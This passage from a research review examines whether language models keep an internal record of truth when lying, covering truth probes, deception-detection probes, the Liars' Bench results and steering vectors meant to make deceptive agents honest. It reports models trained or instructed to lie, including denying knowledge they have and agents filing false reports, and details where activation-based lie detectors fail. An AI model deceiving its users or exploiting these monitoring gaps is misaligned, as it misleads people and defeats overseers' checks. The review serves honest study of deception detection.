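Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of prompt to predict whether the output should be "True" or "False". At layer 16 of the 8B Llama, the probe based on Bürger and colleagues' method was 83% accurate under truthful prompts and 79% under deceptive ones. Long and colleagues infer that the model still represents whether the statement is true and changes its choice of token in later layers. This is plausible, but their probes can't establish it, because the required output under a deceptive prompt is always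 the opposite of the truth. Reversing the sign of a probe for the output therefore gives a probe for the truth.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The average features under truthful and neutral prompts were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while those under deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. But these features were averaged over whole datasets, and if a feature responds to true statements under one prompt and to false ones under the other, its average over a balanced set doesn't change. The shift therefore shows that the model represents the instruction to deceive, but it doesn't show that the model's representation of truth has flipped.

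The equation for negation can also describe what Campbell and colleagues found, with the prompt in place of polarity. Let t be 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let s be 1 under an honest prompt and −1 under a lying one. The model should answer "True" when st is 1. Suppose the activation contains

t·u + st·v

where u and v are at right angles. As with negated statements, a probe fitted under an honest prompt then works under a lying one while u is longer than v, as in the earlier layers, and reverses once v is longer. In neither case has the record of truth, u, disappeared.

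*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this kind of reversal in a model trained with rewards to deceive. The prompt gave Gemma-2-9B a secret value, 0 or 1, and training rewarded the model for reporting it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. By the end of training, the model gave every rival a wrong answer. A truth probe fitted at the final layer on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

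The second probe had about twice as many examples and needed labelled conversations with rivals, which a researcher wouldn't have for an undetected lie. It may also have read a copy of the value in the prompt. When the model had to infer the value, none of Jayabahu's versions deceived reliably. The result still matters for monitoring, because a truth probe's failure on lies doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

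### Probes trained to detect deception

A researcher can also train a probe directly on deception, using the same statements under honest and deceptive instructions, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did in 2025. According to Jayabahu, their linear probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception left out of training. Al Zami and colleagues cite the same work for the weakness that such probes can respond to scenarios that merely involve deception.

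Later tests have been less favourable. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced. At a threshold that flags only 1% of ordinary answers as lies, probes trained on instruction pairs perform near chance on most of its datasets.

The hardest dataset contains lies about knowledge, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question it has shown it can answer. At layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12. A similar probe at the middle layer had a high AUROC but still caught none of the lies at the threshold used, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect lies in practice.

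Wording explains much of the apparent detection here. For the Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so a rule that only checks for a denial has an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." In the middle layer, directions from deceptive and honest role-play separated these lies from the honest replies no better than random directions could.

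Another direction is the difference in mean activations between 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. This is one of the closest tests of dishonesty so far, because the denial's wording stays the same while the model's ability to answer changes. The questions also change, so the direction could partly reflect their subjects.

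Al Zami and colleagues also tested six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers. None caught more than 47% of the lies on average in any model. They cite a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues of two newer reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, trained to deny things they demonstrably knew. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models, but a language model that read their written reasoning remained a strong detector.

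### Making an answer honest

Changing a verdict from TRUE to FALSE is much easier than making a dishonest model honest. A model that follows an instruction to lie answers FALSE to true statements and TRUE to false ones. Pushing every activation towards TRUE corrects only the first error, and pushing towards FALSE corrects only the second. Marks and Tegmark reversed verdicts on Spanish translations by using each statement's label to choose which way to push, and a successful push made a correct verdict wrong.

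Such a push changes t, the model's record of whether the statement is true. An honesty intervention should instead change s, which determines how the answer depends on t, without changing t itself. One fixed vector can do this only if the model represents s along a direction that later layers use. Zou and colleagues' direction is a candidate because it comes from instructions rather than from true and false statements.

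Recent experiments on AI agents, which act over many steps, give this idea partial support. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) computes the average difference in activations between honest and deceptive runs and adds it at every layer when a probe predicts deception. Of 216 runs that had been deceptive, 121 (56%) became honest and 7 became invalid. These results use the strength that produced the most honest outcomes, so they may overstate the effect.

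*The Agent Knew* (2026) compares several directions for reducing false reports by agents. The directions that best detected lies didn't reduce them, even at very large strengths. A separate honesty direction lowered the share of lies to 0.45, compared with 0.67 for a random direction of the same strength. But it also made the outputs longer and left fewer usable reports (80% versus 96%), and its effect didn't carry over when the agents continued their tasks from start to finish. In a much smaller test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception direction detected lies well, but subtracting it restored the truth in none of eight cases.

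Local changes can therefore restore correct answers that a model has the information to give. This works most reliably when the activations come from an honest run of the same question, and much less reliably with one fixed direction. It is harder to establish whether the restored answers are honest, because most of these experiments score outputs against the facts. An honest answer should match the one the model gives under no pressure, even when that answer is wrong. In Campbell and colleagues' data, 35% of the judgements about chemical elements were wrong under the honest prompt. If copying the heads' activations restores honesty, the altered run should get the same statements wrong as the honest run, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.
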